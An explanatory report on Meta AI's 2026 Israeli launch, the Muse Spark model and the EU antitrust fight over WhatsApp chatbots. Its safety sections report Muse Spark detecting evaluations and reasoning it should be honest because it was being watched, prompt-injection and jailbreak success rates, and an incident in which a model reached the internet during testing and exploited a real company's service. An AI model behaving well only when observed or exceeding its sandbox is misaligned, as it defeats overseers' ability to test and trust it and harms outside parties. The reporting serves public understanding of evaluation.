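# The launch of Meta AI in Israel in 2026 and its problems

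## Meta AI before it reached Israel, 2023 to early 2026

On 30 June 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its free AI assistant, Meta AI, in Israel in Hebrew. Israelis could use it in WhatsApp, in its own app and at meta.ai. *העוזר האישי של מטא מגיע לישראל, אבל לא הכול חלק* (טרבלסי, 2026), published in the business daily Globes on 18 July, describes a test of the assistant that found some problems.

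Meta AI was almost three years old when it launched in Israel in 2026. It had started in the United States and spread to dozens of countries, though it reached Europe only after a long delay and received some poor reviews.

### Assistants and language models

An AI assistant is a program that takes questions and requests in ordinary language and replies in the same way. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, described Meta AI in its press release *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025) as a service that responds to general-purpose queries of various kinds and offers interaction similar to that of a virtual assistant. "General-purpose" means that people can ask about unrelated subjects, such as flights, algebra or what to cook for dinner, whereas an airline's chatbot deals with flights.

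Meta AI produces its answers with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are often only parts of words. Given a question, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a fluent reply can still be wrong.

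To turn a model into an assistant, a company adds a chat window, instructions on how to behave, and often a search engine and an image generator. The same assistant can therefore run on different models over the years. Meta AI began on a model called Llama 2, and by the time of the Israeli launch it ran on a newer one, Muse Spark.

People ordinarily install OpenAI's app or open its website to use ChatGPT, but Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and requires neither step. *Meta AI Lands in MENA, Bringing Smarter Conversations to Your Favorite Apps* (Ranjan, 2025) reproduces Meta's announcement for the Middle East, which advertised that people needed no downloads or sign-ups, just a blue circle in an app they already had. In a group chat, anyone could type "@Meta AI" and get an answer that the whole group could read.

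Having the assistant in WhatsApp helps Meta because the app has more than two billion users, and the company does not have to persuade any of them to install something new. This is convenient for users, but it also puts Meta's assistant, which they may not have asked for, beside their private conversations.

### Releases from 2023 to 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented Meta AI on 27 September 2023 at Connect, the company's developer conference. Much of the show was about fun, according to Oreskovic (2023) in *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta’s plan to catch up on AI*. Meta had signed up Snoop Dogg, Kendall Jenner, Tom Brady, Paris Hilton and other celebrities as the faces of chatbots, which answered in text while an animated face laughed or rolled its eyes. Zuckerberg played a Dungeons and Dragons-style game with the Snoop Dogg character on stage.

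The plainer features lasted longer. The assistant worked with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Meta showed Emu, a tool that made images from written descriptions. It also connected the assistant to a new version of its Ray-Ban smart glasses, so a wearer could ask aloud how long to cook a chicken and hear the reply through the frame. The American release followed that year.

Meta AI was released more widely in 2024, and by the end of July that year it was available in WhatsApp. Israel Hayom's *WhatsApp can now summarize, translate, and create pictures* reported that it could translate sentences, summarise web pages, solve equations and help with programming. It could also make and edit pictures, animate the ones it had made, and give weather reports and recommendations based on the user's location. When asked to speak "argentino", it answered in Argentinian slang. The newspaper produced the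 item with a generative AI company, using foreign papers such as Argentina's Clarín, so the list is better evidence of what the assistant offered than of how well it worked.

Meta launched the assistant in the Middle East and North Africa in February 2025, adding support for Arabic. It named ten countries in the announcement: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Morocco, Iraq, Algeria, Jordan, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. The assistant now ran on Llama 3.2. Meta promised more features for the region, including automatic dubbing of short videos and "Imagine Me", which generated imaginary portraits of users from their photos. It said the assistant had nearly 700 million monthly users across 42 countries and 13 languages.

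Meta AI did not reach Europe until March 2025, and the reason for that delay is public. According to ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025), the Irish data protection authority stopped the release in June 2024 because Meta wanted to train its AI on what EU users had put on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta went ahead, it said the European release had taken longer than expected because of a "complex legislative system". It also told the news agency that it had not trained Meta AI on information from European users of its apps. Over the following weeks, Meta added the assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger in six European languages, across 41 countries and 21 overseas territories.

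A month later, in April 2025, Meta released a separate Meta AI app. Until then, the company had relied on apps people already used for other purposes. Now it was also competing with ChatGPT as a standalone assistant, almost two and a half years after OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT.

### What reviewers found wrong

The complaints about Meta AI in 2024 were minor. In WhatsApp, it could not summarise a YouTube video, and users could not edit a request after sending it, which Google's and OpenAI's assistants allowed. Some people also disliked the bar labelled "Meta AI" that had appeared above their chats. Better answers would not have resolved that complaint, because these users did not want the assistant there at all, or at least not in that spot.

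In August 2025, four months after the separate app appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (2025) was harsher, calling the app "an under-personalized and inconsistent experience" and judging that Meta had a long way to go to match its rivals. This was awkward for Meta because it was spending billions on AI, and the app was the fullest public display of the results. The lack of personalization was also surprising, given how much Meta knows about its users.

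None of this counts heavily against the assistant that Israelis received, because Bloomberg's reviewer was judging the app as it was in August 2025, and Meta introduced Muse Spark only in April 2026. The review does show that Meta's assistant had a poor reputation before it reached Israel.

### What Israel had before June 2026

As far as the public record shows, Meta did not officially offer the assistant in Israel before 30 June 2026. The regional launch in February 2025 covered ten countries, including Israel's neighbours Egypt and Jordan, but not Israel. A July 2024 item in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom described the assistant's features but did not indicate that it worked in Israel.

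Launch-day reports also suggest that Meta had not offered the assistant in Israel before. In the Globes article *מטא משיקה את עוזר ה-AI האישי בישראל ובעברית. מה זה אומר?*, טרבלסי (2026) wrote that Meta AI was coming to Israel for the first time. Walla's *גם בעברית* (2026) presented full Hebrew as a first for Israel. In ynet's *בוואטסאפ ובמשקפיים*, קאהאן (2026) wrote of an "official" landing and a first release in Hebrew. That wording leaves open the possibility that some Israelis had already used the assistant unofficially in another language, though not as a service Meta offered them.

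WhatsApp's Writing Help feature rewrites a message before the user sends it. The user types, taps a pencil icon and chooses among versions in a professional, humorous or supportive tone. The feature launched in English, in the United States and some other countries. ynetnews' *WhatsApp launches AI-powered writing assistant* reported that Israelis would have to wait, with no announced date for Hebrew or for local availability. Writing Help is not Meta AI, so this is only indirect evidence about the assistant, but it fits a pattern in which Meta released AI features elsewhere first and gave Israelis neither a date nor a reason.

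Meta does not appear to have explained the wait. On launch day, קאהאן noted that strict privacy regulation had sometimes delayed similar launches in the United States and Europe, but did not give this as the reason for the wait in Israel.

### WhatsApp's rule on rival chatbots

Before Meta AI reached Israel, Meta became involved in a legal dispute in Europe over which AI assistants people may use inside WhatsApp. The dispute is relevant to Israel because Meta AI later arrived there mainly through WhatsApp.

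Businesses connect their computer systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta's contracts call the WhatsApp Business Solution. A shop can use it to send order notifications, for instance. AI companies used the same interface to let people chat with their assistants inside WhatsApp. Until January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke this way. Microsoft's Copilot was also available.

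On 15 October 2025 Meta added a new clause to the contract. The Italian authority's decision of 25 November, AGCM (2025), reproduces it in full. Makers of large language models, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies are "strictly prohibited from accessing or using the WhatsApp Business Solution" to offer such technologies when these are "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". On that wording, a travel agency can keep a chatbot that handles bookings, because the AI is incidental to selling trips, but ChatGPT is barred, because the AI is the whole product. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" which technologies count as similar and how to settle borderline cases. The rule applied immediately to companies new to WhatsApp, while those already there had until 15 January 2026 to comply.

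The Italian authority was already investigating Meta when the rule appeared. It had opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp in March without users asking for it, placing it prominently on the screen and inside the search bar. The authority suspected that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to win the market for AI assistants rather than competing on merit. In November it expanded the case to cover the new rule. By then it had also noticed that Meta had added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option when forwarding a message.

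In its November decision, the authority argued that the rule cut rivals off from WhatsApp's more than 37 million users in Italy, over half the population, just as the market was forming. It cited estimates that the EU market for generative AI would grow from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to $11.7 billion in 2026. It reasoned that users who found only one assistant in WhatsApp would get used to it and become reluctant to switch, and that only Meta AI would be able to learn from its conversations with WhatsApp users and give them increasingly personal answers. The authority argued that the damage would be irreparable by the time it reached a final decision.

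AGCM records that Meta confirmed at a hearing in October 2025 that the new terms would exclude these companies, so their loss of access is a fact. The lock-in is still a prediction, and it depends partly on the assistant getting better at personal answers as people use it. Bloomberg's reviewer had just found Meta's app "under-personalized". The review covered the separate app rather than the assistant in WhatsApp, and a weak product may improve, but it suggests that the personalised advantage the authority feared had not yet appeared by August 2025.

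On 24 December 2025 the authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms immediately while the investigation continued, according to AGCM's *Meta AI* (2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed". According to Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025), a spokesperson said that AI chatbots put a strain on Meta's systems "that they were not designed to support".

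The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had opened its own investigation on 4 December. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose interim measures, which are orders that apply during a case. Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*, explains that the Commission may do this only in urgent cases, where competition is at risk of serious and irreparable damage.

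On 4 March, Meta began letting rival assistants back into WhatsApp for a fee. On 15 April, the Commission objected that the fee was at first sight equivalent in practice to the old ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. It also extended its case to Italy, which it had previously left to the Italian authority. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, but this did not settle the dispute.

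On 9 June 2026, three weeks before the Israeli launch, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival general-purpose assistants to WhatsApp (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, under which access was free. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029.

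Meta responded more sharply this time, calling the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It argued that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now get for free a product that ordinary businesses pay for.

The objection has some merit. OpenAI may not need free help from a competitor, since ChatGPT gained its users through its own website and app. טרבלסי observed that Israeli consumers were already used to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini before Meta AI arrived, which suggests that an assistant can succeed without WhatsApp. But the objection is much weaker for a small company like the one behind Luzia, because WhatsApp may be its cheapest way to find users. The objection also doesn't account for the size of the fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition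 chief, said that competitors could not sustain it economically, though she did not give the figures an outsider would need to judge that claim.

The Italian authority closed its investigation of Meta in June 2026 because the Commission had taken over the case (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) adds that the authority lost its jurisdiction when the Commission extended its own case to Italy. It is less clear what happened to the original Italian complaint, which was that Meta had put the assistant in WhatsApp without being asked. The Commission's announcement of 9 June deals with access for rivals and does not mention that complaint.

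The EU case is still open. Meta challenged the order at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta. In October the Commission published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists the arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified keeping them out, and that the fee had given them meaningful access again. The main investigation has no deadline. So far, the Commission has found only that Meta appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law, a lower standard than a final ruling requires.

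None of this gives Israelis a choice of assistants inside WhatsApp. The October 2025 clause does not name any country, and the Commission's order is based on European competition law and Meta's position in the European Economic Area, which does not include Israel.

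## Muse Spark, the model behind the assistant

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, less than three months before the Israeli launch. It was the company's first new model in a year and followed an expensive attempt to recover from the previous model's failure.

### Why Meta rebuilt its AI work

Meta's previous model, Llama 4, was poorly received when it came out in April 2025. Meta made matters worse with its use of benchmarks, the standard tests that AI companies use to compare their models. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later admitted it had raised some scores by using unreleased versions of Llama 4, each tuned for a particular kind of task. The released version did worse. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the model on the test questions, which an executive denied at the time.

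In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took over a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from rivals with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026, nearly double its 2025 total, according to Ynetnews' *Meta unveils Muse Spark AI model to regain ground* (2026).

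The new unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods for designing and training models. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes the first result, Muse Spark, as "small and fast by design". A longer technical post from Meta with the same main title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), reports that researchers trained a series of small models to measure how performance grew with computing power. They concluded that the new method needed less than a tenth of the training compute that Llama 4 Maverick had needed to reach the same level. The model's small size also makes each answer cheaper to produce, which matters because Meta offers the assistant for free.

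Anyone could download the Llama models and run them on their own computers, but Meta kept Muse Spark on its own servers. An Israeli researcher who wanted to measure the model's Hebrew therefore could not simply download it. In April, Meta let only selected partners connect their software to the model. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

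Muse Spark first powered the Meta AI app and the meta.ai website. On 12 May, seven weeks before the Israeli launch, Meta announced that it was starting to bring the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

### How Muse Spark answers a request

Suppose someone photographs the inside of a refrigerator and asks what to cook for dinner. The picture shows eggs, half a cabbage, a tub of yoghurt and a pot with its lid on.

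Muse Spark first has to read both the question and the picture, which it can do because it is multimodal, meaning it accepts images as well as text. Meta has not published the details, but models of this kind usually divide a picture into small patches and turn each patch into numbers, which they process together with the tokens of the question. The model can then connect the word "cook" with the part of the picture that shows eggs.

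Meta AI also has a tool for locating things in pictures. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison asked the assistant at meta.ai which tools it had, and it described 16, which he discusses in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026). One of them takes a picture and the names of some objects, and returns a point, a box or a count for each. Given a photo of pelicans on rocks, the assistant counted 25 and numbered each bird. It could presumably count the eggs too. The contents of the pot are harder, because the photo does not show them, and a language model may guess instead of asking.

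The user can choose between Instant mode, which answers at once, and Thinking mode, which reasons first and takes longer. Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) notes that rivals had offered such a choice for some time. Willison tried both modes on a favourite test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Instant mangled the bicycle, while Thinking got its shape right and added a helmet for the pelican. Instant is probably enough for a quick omelette recipe, but Thinking is more useful for planning a dinner for four that must be ready in twenty minutes when one person can't eat eggs.

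In Thinking mode, Muse Spark works as a reasoning model, Meta's first. It generates intermediate text before answering. In this case, it might list the ingredients, drop the eggs and check whether the rest makes a meal. The model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized long thinking. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

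For larger jobs, the assistant can run several copies of the model, called subagents, at the same time. Meta's example is a family trip to Florida, with one subagent drafting the itinerary, another comparing Orlando with the Keys and a third finding activities for children. A slower mode called Contemplating, which Meta planned to add gradually, has several agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results.

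The model can produce many recipes from its training alone, but when it needs other information, it can request a web search by writing a command in a fixed format. The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. Willison's list also included tools for opening web pages, running Python programs, searching Meta's product catalogue and linking a Gmail or Outlook account. The list describes meta.ai on 8 April, so it may not match what WhatsApp users in Israel had in June.

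Finally, the model writes the reply, using the question, the photo, its reasoning and any search results. The reply can also be a small web page. In one of Meta's demonstrations, a pescatarian with high cholesterol asks the model to mark recommended foods in a photo with green dots and the others with red dots, and to include a "health score" out of ten. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the model's health training, but a score of 7 for a plate of food still looks more precise than an estimate from a photograph can be.

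### Answers drawn from Instagram, Facebook and Threads

Meta can give its assistant access to what people post on its social networks, an advantage that OpenAI cannot easily copy. One tool that Willison found searches Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts by meaning, so a search for "quick cabbage dinner" could find a post that uses none of those words. The tool covers only posts created since the start of 2025 that the user has permission to see, so two people could ask the same question and get answers based on different posts.

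Meta's announcement gives the example of looking up a place and seeing public posts from locals. In its App Store listing, Meta also promises restaurant suggestions based on reviews, posts and current trends. Posts are good evidence for questions like these, because the user wants the opinions of people who have eaten somewhere. They are much weaker evidence on whether last week's rice is still safe to eat, because a post can be popular and relevant to the search but still wrong.

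TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse Spark AI model* asked the assistant to search for what people were saying about Bigfoot on Facebook that week and then play a Bigfoot working in a call centre. The assistant found chatter about sightings, which answered the request well, but the same material would mislead someone asking about North American wildlife. Meta has promised to credit the people whose posts it uses, which would at least let users check where a claim came from. Shopping advice calls for even more caution because the assistant draws on what brands and influencers publish, much of it meant to sell things.

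Muse Spark is also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger hides instructions to the assistant in a web page or post. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, 11.7% of such attacks in the AgentDojo test succeeded against Muse Spark, compared with 3.0% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta presented this as a baseline for the future, because most of the attacks it tested need the model to control a user's other accounts and services, which Meta AI did not do at the time.

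### Benchmark results in April 2026

After Llama 4, there was good reason to look for scores that Meta had not produced. Meta gave the testing company Artificial Analysis early access to the model, and the company ran its own benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only three models ranked higher. The table combines those results with some of Meta's own; a dash means the source gives no figure for that rival.

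| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Run by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | 52 | 57 | 53 | 57 | Outside tester | *Life After Llama* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many fields | 39.9% | 41.6% | – | 44.7% | Outside tester | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions in many subjects that include images | 80.5% | – | – | 82.4% | Outside tester | Artificial Analysis |
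| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 89.5% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | Meta | Kahn |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts | 86.4% | 82.8% | – | 80.2% | Meta | *Life After Llama* |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health questions | 42.8% | 40.1% | – | – | Meta | *Life After Llama* |

The outside results support Meta's description of a competitive model that did not lead overall. It did best with pictures and health questions, which suits an assistant that people will show photos of their food, but even the top HealthBench score was less than half of the maximum. Meta also reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure isn't comparable with the 39.9% in the table because it came from Contemplating mode, where several agents work on each question.

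Meta named two weaknesses in Muse Spark, coding and "long-horizon" agentic work, in which a model has to carry out many steps by itself. Outside tests confirmed both. Muse Spark scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, ten points behind GPT-5.4. In a test of professional work tasks that uses a chess-style rating, it scored 1,427, behind GPT-5.4 at 1,676 but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,320. These weaknesses matter little when a user asks for a recipe, but they would matter more if Meta wanted the assistant to carry out errands.

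### Safety evaluations

According to Meta's safety report, dated 28 April, the company could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it rated the model "high risk". After adding training to refuse such requests and systems to detect persistent misuse, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". The finished system refused 98% of dangerous requests in one biology test, more than any of the three rivals. It was less robust against an automated attacker that adapted over several messages, which got forbidden content in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini.

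Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. It called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. This weakens the other results, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Meta looked for this effect in 20 evaluations and found evidence of it in three, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. The company decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

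Meta also tested how often the assistant broke the company's rules on subjects such as suicide and violent crime. It reports that the results met its own requirements in every category, but acknowledges that the industry has no common standard for these risks.

### No published results for Hebrew

Israeli users can learn little from these scores about how well the model handles Hebrew. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which describes the April benchmarks one by one, lists no Hebrew test. The only languages it names are English and Chinese, which were used in a set of questions about pictures. Artificial Analysis' account of the model contains no Hebrew score either. Meta ran its content-safety tests in the most common languages on its services but did not say which languages those were.

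The closest thing to a relevant result comes from a test of personal preferences in English, Portuguese, French, Hindi and Italian. The model was given nine examples of a person's preferred answers and had to predict which of four new answers the same person would choose. It was right about 40% of the time in all five countries tested, compared with 25% for random guessing. That consistency is mildly encouraging, but the test measures how well the model predicts taste, not its grammar or factual accuracy, and none of the five languages is close to Hebrew or written from right to left.

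### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, nine days after the Israeli launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) claims major gains in coding, understanding images, and using tools and computers. Meta also let outside developers pay to use the model, initially in the United States, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 agentic AI model*.

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the new version scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, up from 43 for the first version. The first version had scored 52 in April, before Artificial Analysis changed the index. Rival models scored higher, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, observes that Meta did not compare its model with the newest releases from those two companies.

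For people who use the assistant to look things up, the fall in its hallucination rate from 73% to 38% probably matters more. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate fell because the model declined to answer more often, while its share of correct answers slipped from 45% to 41%.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records a large improvement on prompt injection, with the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo falling to 0.7%. The model also became better at hacking, solving 92.9% of the challenges in one cybersecurity test, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out a "high" risk in that area before safeguards. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* includes an August entry about a Meta model that reportedly gained internet access during a security evaluation because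 of a configuration error and exploited a flaw in a real company's service. The entry lists Muse Spark 1.1 as the system involved.

The new report's capability tests cover agents, coding, health, images and reasoning, but it lists none in Hebrew. Meta had copies of an earlier version of the model review real conversations and suggest improvements. Their comments on non-English conversations included questions about language and cultural accuracy. A model's comments on its own work are weak evidence, and Meta gives no figures and does not name the languages.

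### Muse Image and Muse Video

On 7 July, two days before Muse Spark 1.1, Meta released Muse Image and Muse Video, the first models from Superintelligence Labs for making pictures and videos. Weiss called the results impressive. But a feature in Meta AI let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture, which caused trouble.

Meta included all adults' public profiles by default without asking the account holders, and anyone who objected had to find the right setting and turn the feature off, according to Fstoppers' *'Missed the Mark'*. It also did not tell people when somebody used their photos. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out, and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency also objected, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker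 draws fire over consent* (2026) identifies the underlying dispute as whether a company needs a person's agreement first or may go ahead until that person refuses.

On 10 July Meta withdrew the tagging feature but kept Muse Image itself. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, quotes Meta's statement, which said the company had wanted to offer a creative tool and "give people control" over the use of their public content, but conceded that the feature had "missed the mark". The claim about control is hard to accept, because people can't decide to turn off a feature they have never heard of.

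It is unclear how much of this reached Israel that month. Muse Spark did, since it powered the assistant at the launch. Meta describes version 1.1 as its successor in Meta AI, but Dawan Africa's *Meta introduces Muse Spark 1.1 for enhanced coding and computer use* mentions only Thinking mode in the app and on meta.ai. An Israeli using WhatsApp in mid-July, when Globes published its test, may therefore have been using either version. Muse Image went first to users in the United States, according to Kata's *Meta Launches Muse Image* (2026), while Fstoppers reports that it reached WhatsApp in "select markets" without listing them. Neither mentions Israel, and there is no clear evidence that Israelis could use Muse Video either. Israelis may still have been exposed to the tagging feature, because American users can see public Instagram accounts in Israel and the reports mention no exception for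 accounts abroad.

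## The June 2026 launch in Israel and the first reviews

Meta announced the Israeli launch on the morning of Tuesday 30 June 2026. Nevo Trabelsi (טרבלסי) had reported it on Globes by 09:57. Raphael Kahan (קאהאן) reported it on ynet about an hour later, and Walla published its report at 11:29.

Trabelsi's test of the assistant appeared on Saturday 18 July. On 25 July, Moshe Lampert (2026) reported in *וואטסאפ משתנה*, for the Israeli news site Arutz 7, that Meta was adding the assistant to WhatsApp Web, the browser version of WhatsApp.

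### Why some accounts give July as the launch date

*Meta AI Lands In Israel* (2026), from the public relations site Everything PR, dates the launch to "early July 2026", but it took place on 30 June. The mistake is easy to make because some later coverage used the present tense. On 4 July the television station Channel 13 posted a clip from its morning show, *מה עומד מאחורי הפיצ'ר החדש בוואטסאפ?* (2026), with a caption describing Meta as launching the assistant. Two and a half weeks after the launch, the headline of the Globes test still described the assistant as one that "is coming to Israel". The browser version also came out in July.

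### What Meta offered, and at what price

The central promise was conversation in natural Hebrew. According to Kahan, Israelis could also create and edit images and videos by describing what they wanted, and send photos for analysis. In one of his examples, a user could send a screenshot of a chat and ask for advice about it without leaving WhatsApp. Kahan does not name the video tool, but it cannot have been Muse Video, which Meta released a week later.

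Users could also link outside services such as Gmail and Outlook. Kahan does not say whether this worked inside WhatsApp or only in the Meta AI app and on the website. The Yeshiva World's *META AI ARRIVES IN ISRAEL*, published in New York that evening, lists the same features but attributes the email link to Meta's statements. It follows the ynet report so closely that it adds little independent confirmation.

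Meta's App Store description of the Meta AI app, which is not specific to Israel, says people can also upload videos, PDFs and other documents. None of the launch-day reports mentions documents, so it is uncertain whether uploading them worked in Hebrew from the start.

The assistant was free, and Channel 13's headline described it as "no limit, no payment." The "no limit" part is less certain, because Meta was already preparing to charge for some AI features elsewhere. In May, Ynetnews' *Meta launches premium subscriptions for WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook* reported that the company would test paid plans called Meta One, some of them for AI users, in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. It also described WhatsApp Plus, which costs $2.99 a month and offers extras such as profile customization.

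On launch day, Kahan recommended the assistant to owners of Meta's smart glasses. Five days later, Ynetnews published his report on a backlash against Meta One Premium, a $20-a-month subscription. Without it, owners got only three free hours of a feature that ran on the glasses themselves and cost Meta nothing in cloud computing. The charge was for that feature of the glasses, not for the assistant in WhatsApp.

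### Whether the launch included Instagram and Facebook

Reports differ on which platforms would include the tool. According to Channel 13's caption, it "will be embedded" in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Trabelsi and Kahan, both writing on the day of the announcement, name only WhatsApp, the app and the website.

Instagram and Facebook were most likely not part of the launch. The launch-day lists are better evidence than the Channel 13 caption because they match and describe where people could open the assistant that day, while the caption is in the future tense and gives no date.

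The confusion probably has two causes. Kahan mentions Instagram, Facebook and Threads as sources for the assistant's answers, but The Yeshiva World shortens this to "deep integration" with WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A reader could easily take that to mean that the assistant had a button in all four. Meta's launch in the Middle East and North Africa had also been broader, offering the assistant on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger at once (Meta, 2025). Someone who knew about that launch could reasonably have expected the same in Israel.

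The difference mattered less than it might seem, since Israelis with WhatsApp could use the assistant there. But someone looking at a restaurant's Instagram page had to switch apps to ask about it, even though Instagram posts might contain the answer.

### WhatsApp's reach and the rivals already there

Israeli commentators disagreed about how much WhatsApp would help. Hadar Aviel, Channel 13's technology expert, called Meta's presence on all the platforms its "very big advantage". Kahan expected Meta to have trouble persuading people to switch because the market was already full of strong competitors, though he also described Israelis as unusually quick to adopt new technology.

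Both can be right. WhatsApp makes it almost effortless to try Meta AI, but it does much less to keep people using it once they know how good the answers are and can compare them with ChatGPT's. People who adopt new tools quickly may also drop them quickly, and many of them had presumably chosen an assistant before Meta AI arrived.

No official statistic shows how large the advantage was. Everything PR gives a precise figure for the number of Israelis reached, but no official source supports it, so it is not a sound basis for judging the launch. Even a reliable count of WhatsApp users would show only how many people could have tried the assistant, not how many noticed it, asked it something or came back. Journalists' descriptions of ChatGPT and Gemini as established in Israel are plausible, but they are judgements and give no market shares.

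### The Globes test of 18 July

Globes labelled Trabelsi's article a "technology test". According to the article's summary, the launch increased competition for consumers and the WhatsApp integration makes things easier for users. The summary also mentions "several obstacles on the way" without naming them.

The headline's phrase "not everything is smooth" is no more specific. Neither line shows that the assistant wrote bad Hebrew, invented facts or answered slowly, and neither ranks it against ChatGPT or Gemini. The praise concerns how easily people can reach the assistant, not the quality of its answers.

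Little other evidence is available to compare with the test. The launch-day reports in ynet and Walla describe what Meta was offering, and Lampert's article describes an update. No similar Israeli test from July or August 2026 appears to be on record, nor any systematic collection of complaints from Israeli users. The lack of such records is weak evidence either way, since people may have been satisfied, or may have tried the assistant once and gone back to ChatGPT without complaining.

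### Different kinds of problem

"Obstacles" could cover several quite different things. Suppose a woman in Haifa wants to know which pharmacy is open on Saturday evening.

No published Israeli example from these weeks documents the assistant giving a wrong answer, such as sending a user to a pharmacy that closed last year. Kahan did point to a possible source of such errors, saying that the assistant relies on social media posts while its rivals rely largely on web links. He added that people who trust those posts will be happy with the results.

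If an Instagram user finds no way to ask Meta AI a question there, a feature is missing, and they would have to open another app however good the answers might be. WhatsApp Web had a similar gap at first. Until the update arrived, anyone using it on a work computer had to switch to their phone or go to meta.ai.

A gradual rollout looks much the same to the user but has a different cause. Lampert wrote that the July update would let people ask questions, get advice and make images in WhatsApp Web, and that Meta had begun releasing it in stages. The woman in Haifa might therefore lack a button that her neighbour already had. Her complaint would be accurate when she made it, but it would be out of date if the update reached her a week later. Lampert gives no date by which all Israelis would have the update, and nothing indicates that Meta released it in response to the Globes test.

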